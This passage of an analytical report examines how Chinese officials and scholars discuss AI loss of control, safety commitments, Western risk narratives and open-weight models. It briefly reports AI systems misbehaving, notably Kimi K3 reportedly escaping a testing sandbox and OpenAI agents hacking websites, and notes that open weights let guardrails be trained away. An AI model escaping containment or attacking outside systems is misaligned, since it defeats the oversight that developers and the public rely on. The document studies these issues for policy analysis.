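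Recent incidents had made the danger less theoretical. In August, researchers said that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, had got around a sandbox, a closed environment for testing, at Britain's AI Security Institute. On 1 September Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, called for particular vigilance against frontier models that escape sandboxes and attack real systems outside. Two weeks later the state security minister, Chen Yixin, said that advanced American models could endanger China's critical infrastructure. Unlike Wang, who was worried about what a model might do on its own, Chen was worried about others turning a foreign technology against China.

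Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun also used this language on 15 September, when he asked for prompt safeguards to keep AI from "getting out of control", according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026). He was answering questions about American researchers who feared human extinction, but he did not repeat that fear.

### What would people lose?

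*Qiushi* published Wen Ping's essay "Let technology always remain a human tool" two days before Xi's speech. The essay is the fullest statement in the party press of what human control of AI should mean, but it does not use the word *shikong* (loss of control) or discuss machines that resist their operators.

The essay begins with everyday worries that people may give up their own judgement and submit to an algorithm's prediction, and that workers may become mere appendages who label data. It attributes these problems to a mistaken belief that algorithms, data and computing power should set the standard for decisions in business, government and society. It traces this belief to "Western instrumental rationalism", the habit of judging everything by efficiency, and responds with Marx's view that machines extend human abilities and should not dominate people.

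The central idea is *zhutixing*, usually translated as "subjectivity", which here means people's position as those who think, choose and act. According to Wen Ping, people can lose it without noticing. They start to describe personal growth in "parameters", see other people as "user profiles", and judge their relationships by input and output. The more serious danger is that ordinary people become "data nodes" when AI decides who receives information, resources and opportunities, and they can neither understand nor question how it decides.

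On this account, people can lose control even if every machine does exactly what its operator wants. An airline's booking system or a school's admissions algorithm could take away people's agency while working as intended. Some Western researchers describe a similar process as "gradual disempowerment". Most AI alignment research, however, aims to make systems follow their developers' intentions, which for Wen Ping would not be enough.

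The essay proposes several remedies: laws on data and algorithmic decisions, ethics reviews throughout a product's life, duties for companies, and public education about how AI works. It supports its argument with Chinese classics. The *Book of Changes* places the Way (*dao*) above the implement (*qi*), and Confucius said that a gentleman is not a utensil, so people should not let their tools define them.

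The essay's weakness is that it does not address the state's own use of algorithms. Wen Ping wants platforms and developers to answer for abuses, but the government also uses algorithms to distribute information and opportunities, and citizens have even less chance to question those. The argument would also apply to the censorship system. The essay is good evidence of an accepted view, but it does not establish official doctrine. Arcesati makes the same reservation, while taking the essay as a sign that the party may be leaning toward this wider idea of control.

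In January 2026 CISS, Fu Ying's centre at Tsinghua, found that Chinese writers have no established definition of loss of control in AI. They generally treat it as the opposite of control, so anything that falls short of a given definition of control counts as losing it. The same term can therefore describe an agent that misbehaves at work, terrorists who obtain weapons knowledge, and an AI system that seizes power. This usage does not separate a lapse that an engineer can correct in an hour from one that nobody could reverse, and the international debate is mainly about the second kind.

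In *Risk Transformation and Ethical Responses in the Age of ASI*, Yang Qingfeng's team at Fudan (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) discusses artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI that exceeds human abilities, and criticizes three common assumptions: that ASI will develop smoothly out of today's AI, that experts can sort AI systems into levels, and that AI is only a tool. They argue that the last is short-sighted because it hides a risk that ordinary tools do not have. They call this "spherical risk", borrowing from the German philosopher Peter Sloterdijk. People would come to live inside intelligent systems, as they now live inside a society, and the conditions of human existence would change.

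They propose an "intelligent contract" between people and machines. Software would watch for ethical conflicts as they occur. It would suspend a disputed action, using a logic with four truth values instead of the usual two, and refer the question to people for a final decision. They also propose an "Ethicist AI" to carry out these contracts.

The proposal depends on the superintelligence honoring the contract. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a state may abandon an agreement it made out of necessity once it becomes powerful enough. They answer that their contract would be "positive", meaning that it would not rest on fear or scarcity. But a superintelligence would by definition be the more powerful party, and the contract's positive basis gives it no evident reason to obey the software's command to stop. The Fudan team and Wen Ping agree that humans should make the final decisions, but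 disagree about whether calling AI a tool helps to ensure this.

### An association instead of an institute

After Britain and the United States announced AI safety institutes in November 2023, the scientists and diplomats who worried about these risks wanted their own organization. Through 2024, groups in Beijing and Shanghai competed to become the Chinese version, and several websites claimed to represent it. Zeng Yi presented a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network" at the United Nations that September. In February 2025 its supporters launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) at a side event of the Paris summit, where Xue Lan introduced it as China's counterpart to the foreign institutes.

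It has eight founding members:

- **Universities and research institutes:** Tsinghua, Peking University and the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences.
- **State-backed laboratories:** the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, which Andrew Yao leads.
- **Government think tanks:** CAICT and the China Center for Information Industry Development, both under the industry ministry.

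Tsinghua is the centre of the network, and the association's address and telephone number are there.

Singer and colleagues offer several reasons why China chose a network instead of a testing institute like Britain's. The government did not have to choose a winner among the rival groups. It could also take part in international discussions without creating a body that might impose tests on Chinese developers, at a time when DeepSeek's success had made it eager for faster growth. Canada, France and India had already set up networks. Britain's institute started with about £50 million a year and had over 100 full-time staff, while Singer and colleagues found no separate budget or staff for the Chinese association. Fu Ying said it had government support, but they could not establish which ministry provided it.

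The association addresses foreigners first. Its website was only in English, and its English name puts safety before development, while its Chinese name reverses the order. In the English version of the launch document, the members propose to "set early warning thresholds" for AI systems that may pose catastrophic or existential risks. The Chinese version refers to giving early warning about such systems but does not mention thresholds. The English wording is a stronger commitment, because a threshold commits people to act at a defined point.

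The association has since done little under its own name. In July 2025 it convened the session of the World AI Conference at which Chinese companies updated their safety commitments. Most of the practical work has come from its members. In the same month, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a research group based in Beijing and Singapore, published a framework for managing frontier risks. It has "yellow lines", at which developers should take extra precautions, and "red lines", at which they may have to stop development or release. One red line is a model that makes it easier to obtain harmful biological agents. The framework gives companies the kind of threshold that the association's Chinese text lacks, but it is voluntary.

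### What the companies promised

On 24 December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Zhipu, signed AI Safety Commitments under the AI Industry Alliance, which works closely with CAICT. They promised to set up dedicated safety teams, test their models before and after release, protect their data and infrastructure, accept outside scrutiny, and research the safety of frontier systems, especially agents and robots. CAICT asked them to report by 15 March 2025 how they were implementing the commitments.

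The July 2025 update added a promise to assess the abuse of AI in "frontier fields" more closely, and five more companies signed. The pledge resembles the one that developers made at the Seoul summit in May 2024, which three Chinese companies also joined. But Concordia AI observes that the Seoul text puts more emphasis on defining the level of risk at which a company must act. Without such a level, a company can find a danger in testing, release the model anyway and still claim to have kept its pledge.

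The evidence on whether the companies keep these promises is incomplete and mixed:

- **Testing.** DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and hacking, but it did not publish the results, as Zhang and colleagues note. That may satisfy the promise to test, though outsiders cannot check it.
- **Safeguards.** In November 2025 CAICT published tests of 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu, all signatories. It rated two as high risk and nine as medium. Non-experts obtained working attack code in 32.7% of attempts.
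- **Trends.** Concordia AI's own monitoring found in May 2026 that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control was stagnating. In August it reported that risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold.
- **Organization.** ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, had a new safety department by October 2026, almost two years after the first signing. The last three findings are in the archive of Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*.

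The CAICT tests measured how the models behaved, so they are only indirect evidence about the companies' procedures. A firm could have tested its model carefully and failed to fix it. Still, the results suggest that the commitments had not made the models reliably safe a year after the signing. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), based on its contributors' visit to the July 2026 conference, concludes that Chinese laboratories generally treat safety as a matter of compliance rather than as a research aim of their own. Several people told the contributors that American limits on computing power leave the companies with fewer resources for testing. That is plausible, but it is also a convenient excuse for the companies.

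### Agreement, or shared words?

Sheehan and Singer see a real movement in China toward Western concerns about catastrophic risk. Sheehan bases this mainly on how the idea moved from scientists' papers into official documents. Singer bases it on the company pledge, which he called "a surprising consensus" between leading developers in both countries. Writing with Elmgren and Guest, Singer is more guarded about motives. They believe the experts behind CnAISDA are sincere, but that the government supports it largely because it wants a part in global discussions.

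Alex Colville, writing for the China Media Project, rejects the inference from the pledge. He notes that 10 of the 17 signatories helped draft the chatbot standard, which includes tests of political content. When these companies promise "red-teaming", meaning deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave, they may have that standard's political questions in mind. He adds that some Western safety specialists consider an authoritarian government's use of AI to shape public opinion a catastrophic risk, so in their view China's AI safety system is itself part of the danger.

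Colville is right that the signatures alone prove little about shared aims. But a company can test for both separatism and self-replication, and CAICT's new benchmark covers both content and loss of control. His argument is also weakened by the fact that catastrophic risks appear in domestic documents, such as TC260's framework, the emergency plan and the policy on agents, and not only in texts for foreigners.

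*Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) addresses this question by comparing 44 documents collected in April 2024, 30 Chinese and 14 American. They include laws, standards, company reports and two draft laws by Chinese scholars. The researchers left out international declarations because they wanted to know what each side says domestically. They read every document line by line in its original language and sorted 430 passages by type of risk and method of governance. Two of them then rated the overlap on each topic. "Strong" meant that most or all of the material agreed, "moderate" that there was some agreement but also important differences, and "weak" that the understanding or emphasis mostly differed.

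| Overlap | Risks | Methods of governance |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Lack of transparency to users, poor reliability | Using AI to improve safety, consulting companies and experts |
| Moderate | Lack of robustness, bias, unexplainable decisions, dangerous capabilities, weak cybersecurity | Outside audits, licensing, watermarks, model evaluations, adversarial testing |
| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments, disclosure, controls on inputs, liability, pilot schemes |

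The two countries agree most about ordinary product quality. They agree less about loss of control than the table suggests, because "dangerous capabilities" combines several risks. Siddiqui and colleagues found quite strong agreement on chemical and biological weapons, but only "some evidence" of Chinese concern about models that copy themselves or evade human oversight, which American texts discussed far more. The two sides also sometimes treated the same danger differently. CAICT tested for hazardous chemicals as a kind of forbidden content, alongside gambling and pornography, while Biden's executive order addressed how much AI would add to what a weapon maker could already find on the internet.

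The grades depend on the researchers' judgement, and the researchers did not measure how often two readers would have coded a passage the same way. The Chinese set has 13 company documents against three American ones, so corporate views make up more of it. The biggest problem is that the documents are out of date. Of the 189 American passages, 161 came from the executive branch, many of them from Biden's revoked order, and all the Chinese documents are older than the first version of TC260's framework. A new count would probably find more Chinese concern about loss of control and less official American interest in several of the other topics.

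Specialists disagreed more about the motives behind the 2026 signals than about the facts. Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group, a consultancy, told DigiChina that safety used to come at the bottom of leaders' speeches. She argued that officials saw the dangers of the most advanced systems as distant while Chinese models lagged. Now that the models are close to the frontier, she said, China needs to share international concerns if it wants to lead. She left open whether the change is strategic or opportunistic, and whether action will follow. Arcesati was more doubtful. She said it was unclear whether China's leaders worry about alignment as Western specialists understand it, and that the signs to watch for were more technical safety research or tighter control of the industry.

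Brian Tse, head of Concordia AI, told The Standard that experts in the two countries largely agree on the risks but frame and rank them differently. This is truer of scientists than of regulators. The Asia Society contributors found that Chinese authorities still focused mostly on content, and predicted that proposals about loss of control were unlikely to gain traction. The September statements from the CAC and TC260 make that prediction look too pessimistic, at least in official rhetoric.

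Binding rules are a better test of whether China's leaders fear losing control of AI. China has begun drafting a compulsory national standard on the safety of AI agents, which Tse believes would be the first in the world. Chinese experts were also circulating new drafts of a general AI law in October 2026. Until now, the compulsory checks before a chatbot's launch have dealt mostly with what it may say. If the agent standard forbids developers to release a system unless they show they can stop it when it evades its limits, loss of control will become a legal matter in China.

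## Why do some Chinese scholars treat Western risk warnings as a contest for power?

Chinese officials now warn that AI could escape human control, as many Western researchers have done for years. But some Chinese scholars ask who benefits from such warnings. They suspect that whoever decides which AI risks matter most gains influence over other countries' technology. Most direct this suspicion at the West, but one version of the argument also applies it to China.

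### Defining a risk as a form of power

That version comes from *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?* (Dong, 2025), an essay in the state newspaper China Daily. Dong Ting is an associate research fellow at CISS, Fu Ying's centre at Tsinghua. She opens with a July 2025 speech in Shanghai by Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, who warned that AI might soon surpass people and threaten their survival. Scientists and officials from China, the United States and Europe nodded gravely, but their countries went back to competing. Dong asks why even a threat to survival does not unite people.

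She first argues that AI risk has no agreed measure. Physicists can state a nuclear weapon's blast yield and fallout, and climate scientists have indicators and an increasingly solid consensus. But nobody can convince everyone else that the worst danger from AI is mass unemployment, algorithmic discrimination, a takeover by superintelligent machines, or something people have not yet thought of.

This leaves each party free to promote the risks that suit it. Dong thinks American talk of existential risk from "frontier models" draws attention to Silicon Valley and presents its companies as both the source of the danger and essential partners in controlling it. Europeans prefer to talk about "ethics" and "trustworthy AI", which lets them build on their experience of regulating data. OpenAI emphasizes aligning AI with human goals, a strength of its own research, and other companies pick safety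 benchmarks on which they do well. Professions do the same, with computer scientists warning of technical catastrophe and economists warning of upheaval in the labour market.

Finally, whoever gets a definition accepted shapes the rules. Dong argues that AI governance reverses the usual order of identifying a danger and then designing rules against it. People start with a story about risk and a framework for governing it, then work back to the dangers that would justify them. The definition that wins then passes for "scientific consensus". The meaning of terms such as "unacceptable risk" can decide which companies have an advantage and even affect the world order. One example, which Dong does not discuss, is the EU AI Act. It bans practices that lawmakers class as "unacceptable", and foreign companies that want European customers have to comply.

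Dong concludes that a single global framework is "neither achievable nor necessary". She prefers "competitive governance laboratories", in which countries try different rules, learn from one another's results and keep one another in check. She argues that negotiators should pursue their own agendas while recognizing the legitimate interests behind others', and that the public should develop "risk immunity", the habit of asking who gains from a warning without giving in to panic or utopian promises.

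Her own comparisons weaken the explanation. The effects of nuclear weapons were measurable, but the United States and the Soviet Union still built tens of thousands of them. Greenhouse gas emissions have kept rising despite a solid scientific consensus on climate change. Governments often fail to cooperate against dangers they agree about because each would like the others to make the sacrifices. Disagreement over definitions may make cooperation on AI harder, but it is unlikely to be the main obstacle.

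Using countries as laboratories for regulation raises another difficulty. Countries need a common measure of harm to find out whose rules work best, and Dong says they lack one. They could probably develop one for frequent, visible harms such as fraud, since regulators can count cases. But comparing rules this way would not work for a rare, irreversible accident that crosses borders, because the result would come too late.

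Li Yan, the CICIR scholar who wants scientifically defined risk thresholds, trusts experts more than Dong does. She credits the technical community with rising above "national and parochial interests", while Dong counts computer scientists among the groups whose warnings increase their own importance. Specialists do have careers and budgets to protect, but they can also settle narrow questions by testing, as CAICT did with Chinese coding models.

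### Three deficits and "absolute security"

Zhang Dongdong (2024), a lecturer at the School of Marxism of Dalian Maritime University, makes a version of this argument that is much closer to the official line in *三大全球倡议与人工智能全球治理的新理路* ("The three global initiatives and a new approach to global AI governance"). The article applies three of Xi's foreign policy programmes to AI: the Global Development Initiative of 2021, the Global Security Initiative of 2022 and the Global Civilization Initiative of 2023. For each, Zhang identifies a "deficit", meaning a worldwide problem that countries are failing to govern well.

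| Deficit | Main complaint | Western idea, according to Zhang Dongdong | Chinese alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development | Rich countries take most of the gains and write the rules | Priority development | Common development |
| Security | States rank the risks differently, and Western groups set the standards | Absolute security | Universal security |
| Civilization | The United States builds technology alliances around its own values | Clash of civilizations | Mutual learning |

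"Absolute security" (*juedui anquan*) means seeking complete protection for oneself and one's allies without regard for others' reasonable concerns. States outside the alliance then become targets. "Universal security" (*pubian anquan*) assumes instead that countries' security is connected and that no country can have it alone. Chinese diplomats describe it as "common, comprehensive, cooperative and sustainable".

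Zhang Dongdong observes that some countries worry most about AI as a threat to human existence and others about present harms such as discrimination, surveillance and leaked data. The article treats this as a difference in priorities and does not accuse either side of inventing dangers. It does accuse small groups of Western states of writing standards to suit themselves and using AI safety governance as a tool or weapon against others.

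Zhang Dongdong gives little evidence that the West seeks "absolute security". The article cites other Chinese scholars for this claim and quotes no Western government that holds the doctrine. It also praises the Bletchley Declaration, which came from a British summit, as an unprecedented consensus and urges countries to build on it. That is hard to reconcile with a West that wants security only for itself. The Chinese education ministry funded the article under a project on American "strategic narratives" about AI and how China should respond, so Dong's question about who benefits applies here too.

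### What "overstretching" national security refers to

The same contrast appears in Xi's July 2026 speech. Immediately after asking that AI always remain under human control, Xi called on countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept in the field of AI" and putting one country's security above that of others. He did not name a country. Ng and Chan (2026), reporting for the Associated Press in *China's Xi calls for more global efforts to guide AI*, linked the line to American-led technology restrictions and called it a longstanding complaint. Chinese commerce ministry spokesman He Yadong had used the same wording in November 2024 in response to reports that Washington would restrict sales to as many as 200 more Chinese chip companies (MOFCOM, 2024).

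The United States began limiting China's access to advanced chips and chip-making equipment in October 2022. Trump has largely kept Biden's controls, according to The Korea Times' *Why US chip controls took a back seat at Xi-Trump summit* (2026), and early in his second term he tightened them. On 16 November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the American export control agency, extended the controls to rented computing power. According to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), suppliers now need a licence if they know that advanced chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives a Chinese-owned company more than a set amount of computing power. That amount is equivalent to about 760 of Nvidia's H200 chips.

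The next day, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that the United States had "repeatedly overstretched the concept of national security", The Business Times reported in *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026). The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had expected rented machines abroad to supply nearly a third of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027. BIS defended the rule as a way to keep sensitive technology from threatening American security, according to Mint's *Xi Jinping calls for free and open trade as China threatens retaliation*.

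The Chinese complaint has some force. The rule also requires licences for certain chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, so it restricts countries that are not the rivals Washington fears. The treatment of the H200 is even more awkward for the American case. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell it to China, and BIS's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) then announced case-by-case review. *Technology Restrictions Have Become a Central Instrument of Economic Statecraft* (Esposito and Sergi, 2026) lists the conditions, which include testing in the United States, a limit of half the volume sold to American customers, and a 25% tariff. Trump explained that "the United States is getting 25% of the chips". The limit on volume may serve security, but the tariff doesn't make the chips less useful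 to an army.

This doesn't mean the danger is imaginary. Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser, told Congress that H200 sales would "supercharge Beijing's military modernization", and the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced a bill to let Congress block such exports. American politicians disagreed about a real security question while the president bargained over it.

China also mixes security with bargaining. In June 2026 the commerce ministry banned exports of dual-use goods, which have civilian and military uses, to ten American entities. According to MOFCOM (2026), the purpose was to safeguard "national security and interests" and to answer Washington's listing of "Chinese military companies". China's concept of national security is broader than the American one it criticizes, though Beijing could fairly reply that its ban covers ten entities rather than a whole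 country.

Xi objected to export controls while demanding stronger safeguards, so he was not rejecting warnings about AI itself. His objection is easy to mistake for such a rejection because *anquan* means both "safety" and "security".

### Did Western governments drop safety?

Yao and colleagues at Fudan conclude in a July 2026 report that Western countries have "gradually de-emphasized AI safety in their international agendas" since 2025. This is the opposite of what one would expect if warnings about AI strengthened Western power. They note that the Paris summit of 2025 and the India summit of 2026 turned to development, innovation and investment. They also cite the new names of the British and American safety institutes and a G7 statement of June 2025 on AI and prosperity. In American domestic policy, they point to Trump's deregulation and to the Genesis Mission of November 2025, which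 mobilizes national laboratories and their data for AI-assisted science.

The main observation is sound for the American government, but some of the evidence is weaker. India, which Yao's team elsewhere treats as part of the Global South, hosted the second summit, so its agenda is weak evidence about the West. Britain's renamed institute still tests frontier models, as its work on Kimi K3 shows. Yao and colleagues also find that governments in general, including China's, have made development the central theme of their AI policies.

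The report was also soon out of date. By November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected American and Chinese officials to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. On 19 November, Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

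The Fudan findings are in tension with Dong's essay. In September 2025, eight months after Trump revoked Biden's order on safe AI, she described existential risk as the American narrative. Her description fits American laboratories and researchers much better than it fits the government of the time. It is plausible that Washington's interests had changed and that it now saw safety rules as a handicap in the race with China. But if those interests can explain both the warnings and their disappearance, they cannot show that any particular warning was insincere.

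### The comparison with nuclear weapons

Some scholars make a more technical case against comparing AI to nuclear technology, a common Western way of talking about AI risk. In *跨越核技术类比陷阱* ("Getting past the trap of the nuclear analogy"), published in a Peking University journal, Su Ruolin and Jia Kai (2025) of Shanghai Jiao Tong University reject the idea that governments should control AI as they control nuclear technology. They attribute the idea to Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner who wants limits on the spread of frontier AI, and to Henry Kissinger and the Harvard scholar Graham Allison, who looked to nuclear arms control for ways to prevent an AI arms race. Su and Jia also say that Guterres was taking up Kissinger and Allison's view when he called in July 2023 for an international agency like the one that inspects nuclear sites, but the article they cite appeared three months after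 he spoke.

They accept that both technologies have military and civilian uses and could do great harm. The differences seem larger to them:

| | Nuclear technology | AI |
|---|---|---|
| How it develops | In a few secret, closely guarded laboratories | Through open source and wide use, so it spreads easily |
| What regulators know | What the danger is, but not always who has it | Neither the kind of danger nor where it will appear |
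| How states govern it | Central authority and strict limits | Many overlapping rules and bodies that differ by country |

Su and Jia call the regulators' position on AI "common ignorance". They think AI resembles solar power more than nuclear power, because many people can use and improve it without central control.

They find two fallacies in the analogy between AI and nuclear weapons. The "disruptive technology" fallacy is to compare the two because each stood out from the other technologies of its time, which does not make them similar. This comparison encourages governments to treat AI as a security matter, discourages open source, and draws money away from whatever the next important technology may be. The "Cold War" fallacy is to treat China and the United States like the Soviet Union and the United States. The Cold War rivals traded little and led opposing blocs, while China and the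 United States depend on each other economically and many other countries matter. A treaty on the nuclear model could also backfire. Governments remember that the Non-Proliferation Treaty barred latecomers from acquiring nuclear weapons, and they might rush to develop AI before a similar treaty restricted them.

Their explanation for the Cold War analogy's popularity is similar to Dong's. They say some people sincerely believe it, while others choose it because it supports a policy they already want. They accuse American hawks of using it to rally voters behind a hard line on China. They cite the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which blocked high-end chips, model weights and cloud services for China and several other countries. They take DeepSeek's open models as evidence that such blockades fail. BIS had already said it would not enforce the rule, and has since rescinded it in the same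 document that introduced the controls on rented computing power.

Su and Jia are persuasive about the differences in how AI spreads, but less so when they infer that frightening comparisons exaggerate the danger. If nobody can foresee what will go wrong, we can't be confident that it will be mild. They also overstate how easily AI escapes control. Copying a model is easy, but training the most advanced ones takes enormous numbers of scarce chips, which is why the chip controls hurt. Events have also weakened their point that AI had not yet had a crisis like the one over Cuba in 1962, which pushed the superpowers toward nuclear controls. OpenAI has since acknowledged that its autonomous agents hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal. In September 2026 Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, much like the hotline that Washington and Moscow created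 after the Cuban crisis.

The remedy these scholars propose also repeats the fault they criticize. They want experts to calm the public with analogies that do not cause panic, such as electricity, the internet or food safety. But choosing an analogy to soothe people is as strategic as choosing one to alarm them. It would be better to judge either analogy by whether it predicts how AI will behave.

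### Does an interest make a warning false?

A laboratory may emphasize the dangers it is best placed to solve and still be right about them. Dong accepts this in principle. She writes that "acknowledging construction doesn't mean denying reality" and allows that OpenAI's work on alignment addresses "genuine technical challenges". She also asks for solid technical research and practical safeguards, however people define the risks. But she offers no way to tell whether a self-serving warning is true. People taught "risk immunity" learn to examine motives, but only evidence about the systems can show whether a warning is correct.

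Many of those who warn also have little to gain from American dominance. Hinton left Google in 2023 and has spoken about the danger since, and Bengio works at a university in Montreal. Chinese computer scientists who fear losing control of AI, such as Andrew Yao, are unlikely to want to make Silicon Valley look indispensable. In 2025, more than 200 researchers and former heads of state signed a call for binding "red lines" on AI, as Xiaomeng Lu noted in DigiChina's forum. Dong only partly answers this point. She says she trusts science and recognizes that every profession's warnings reflect its outlook, but she doesn't discuss scientists whose warnings go against their own interests or their country's.

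She goes furthest in examining China's own position. In a Chinese state newspaper, she lists the claim that "AI safety is a global public good" as one narrative alongside the American and European ones. But she describes it more favorably, saying that the other two bring advantages to the US and Europe, while the Chinese one challenges Western dominance. If she applied her method evenly, she would also ask what China gains, such as customers for its technology. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China told DigiChina that the popularity of Chinese open-source models gives Beijing a rare chance to make other countries dependent on Chinese technology. Zhang Dongdong does not ask what China gains and presents Xi's three initiatives as international public goods.

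A poor country may benefit from a free Chinese model or an American safety warning, whatever the motives behind it. Dong's argument holds only in a narrower form: powerful governments and companies influence which of many real dangers are regulated first. China's binding rules, which dealt with chatbots' political content first, are an example.

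## What happens when wide access to AI conflicts with safety?

Chinese officials seldom admit that spreading AI widely can conflict with keeping it safe. Under the party formula "coordinating development and security", they usually argue that the two aims help each other. That argument is hardest to defend for open-weight models, whose trained parameters ("weights") anyone can download and run. These models are China's main way of sharing AI with other countries, and nobody can recall them if they prove dangerous.

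### How officials join the two aims

Chinese leaders treat a lack of development as a source of insecurity. At a summit on Asian security in Shanghai in May 2014, Xi said that for most Asian countries development was the greatest security, though he was talking about regional conflict, not AI. He came close to extending the idea in his July 2026 speech, which asked countries to make AI a driver of "shared prosperity and common security". But he did not say that a country is less safe because it lacks AI, so that step rests on the older doctrine. It is plausible for some dangers, since a bank that cannot afford AI defences is more vulnerable to criminals who use AI. It is less plausible for others, such as loss of control, because a country that does not use AI to run its power grid cannot lose control of such a system.

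Chinese officials also say that poorer countries need help to govern AI as well as to use it. The last proposal of China's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative calls for assistance to close the gap in AI "and its governance capacity". In October 2026 the commerce ministry's spokesperson made the same connection, mentioning the risks of AI spreading or escaping control in one sentence and capacity building in the Global South in the next.

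In *Balancing AI Innovation and Security in China*, Yao Xu (2025) combines these claims under an old party slogan, "two hands, both strong". He recommends "full-cycle governance", in which developers build in security from the research stage, regulators supervise deployment according to risk, and monitoring continues while a system runs. He offers this as a model for countries still building their capacity, and presents open models such as DeepSeek's as a cheap way for them to obtain AI.

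The two recommendations are harder to combine than he implies. Once a foreign company downloads a model, it deploys and operates the model on its own machines, where neither the developer nor a Chinese regulator can intervene. The rest of the cycle then depends on the government of the country where the model runs. This is the best practical reason for capacity building, but capacity building is not a complete answer because a criminal can download the same model wherever supervision is weakest.

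### What open weights give away

People who use a hosted model such as ChatGPT send their questions to the developer's computers and don't get a copy of the model. With open weights, they can run the model on their own machines, keep their data there and adapt the model through further training. Chinese companies usually call this "open source", which is a generous term because they mostly keep the training data and training code private, as ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) points out.

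An episode in June 2026 showed why this matters to countries without leading AI companies. Outlook India's *China Mulls AI Export Controls as Tech Race With US Intensifies*, citing Reuters, reports that the Trump administration barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models. Nobody could immediately check where users were, so the models temporarily went offline worldwide. Washington later eased the controls on Fable. A hospital running its own copy of an open model would not have been affected.

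However, the largest open models are expensive to run. A model with three trillion parameters takes up about 1.5 terabytes even when heavily compressed, which is more than the combined memory of ten Nvidia H200 chips. Most ministries in poor countries would have to use a smaller model or pay someone to host the large one. Open weights still help them, because any hosting company can offer the same model and compete on price.

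Releasing a model's weights makes safety harder to maintain. Developers train a model to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone who has the weights can retrain it to comply and run it without the company's guardrails. The developer cannot see what the user is doing, withdraw access or force an update. A criminal could therefore keep using the model, just as the hospital could have in June.

TC260 had already acknowledged in its 2025 framework that criminals could build malicious models from open ones, and there is now some evidence of misuse. In October 2026 the security company CrowdStrike reported that hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organizations in 14 countries, according to Ding and Anderson in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*. This shows that attackers find the model useful, but not how many of the attacks would have failed without it.

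### Fu Ying and Yoshua Bengio in Paris

Fu Ying defended open models in February 2025 on a panel with Yoshua Bengio, who had just led the *International AI Safety Report*. She said that open source gives people "better opportunities to detect and solve problems" and that big companies' lack of transparency "makes people nervous", according to the BBC's *China's ex-UK ambassador clashes with 'AI godfather' on panel*. Bengio disagreed, because openness also lets criminals misuse the technology.

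In *Cooperation for AI safety must transcend geopolitical interference*, an article she wrote after the panel, Fu (2025) conceded that open source "carries risks", though she thought that in practice people find and fix weaknesses sooner. Bengio conceded that, from a safety point of view, it was easier to spot problems in DeepSeek's model than in ChatGPT. Both Fu and the BBC reported his concession.

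She also wrote that open source fits the Chinese belief in developing AI to benefit people, so in her view the same policy serves both inclusion and safety. In another summary of her remarks, *As long as U.S. and China can cooperate and work together* (Fu, 2025), she presented the case for openness as the view of Chinese academics and companies. She did not claim to speak for the government, a distinction that became important when officials began to draft limits.

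Fu and Bengio were largely discussing different dangers. Fu was thinking of unintended faults, such as bad medical advice from a model. Bengio was thinking of people who want to use a model to do harm. The Chinese word *anquan* covers both. Because the dangers differ, both concessions can be right, but neither is enough to decide whether a given model should be open.

Fu's argument also works better for ordinary software than for AI models. When volunteers find a security hole in an open-source program, the maintainers publish a fix, and users who want to be safe install it. Researchers can find flaws in an open model just as freely, but the developer can fix those flaws or remove dangerous abilities only in the next version, and an attacker will keep using the old one.

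She also compared open models with completely opaque ones, although there are options in between. A company can keep its weights private and still let outside researchers test the model, as developers have done with Britain's AI Security Institute. This gives the public some of the scrutiny that Fu wants, but it would not give a government in Africa its own copy of the model.

The strength of Bengio's objection depends on what the model can do. A model that writes poor code helps criminals little but helps researchers and small businesses a good deal. As models get better at hacking or biology, the harm from misuse grows, but the benefit of outside scrutiny may not. So someone could consistently agree with Fu about the models of early 2025 and with Bengio about those of late 2026.

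### From Xi's endorsement to a draft export rule

In July 2026 Xi told the World AI Conference that countries should seize a "rare, historic opportunity" to encourage open source. In his next point he asked them to prevent abuse and malicious use. He did not say what should happen when an open model with beneficial uses could also be misused. Moonshot announced its powerful Kimi K3 model during the conference and published the weights soon afterwards.

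Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China told DigiChina that the speech showed China wasn't ready to give up open source. She also reported two common arguments that its companies could not keep releasing open models for long. Larger models cost more to train, so companies will be tempted to keep them private and charge for access. More powerful models are also riskier to release. She expected more tests of models' abilities before release and stricter rules on what companies could publish.

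Chinese companies could stop releasing open models because of cost, even if safety were not a problem. Poor countries would lose their free copies either way. When a company withholds a model, it may be protecting the public, its revenue, or both, and outsiders will find it hard to tell which.

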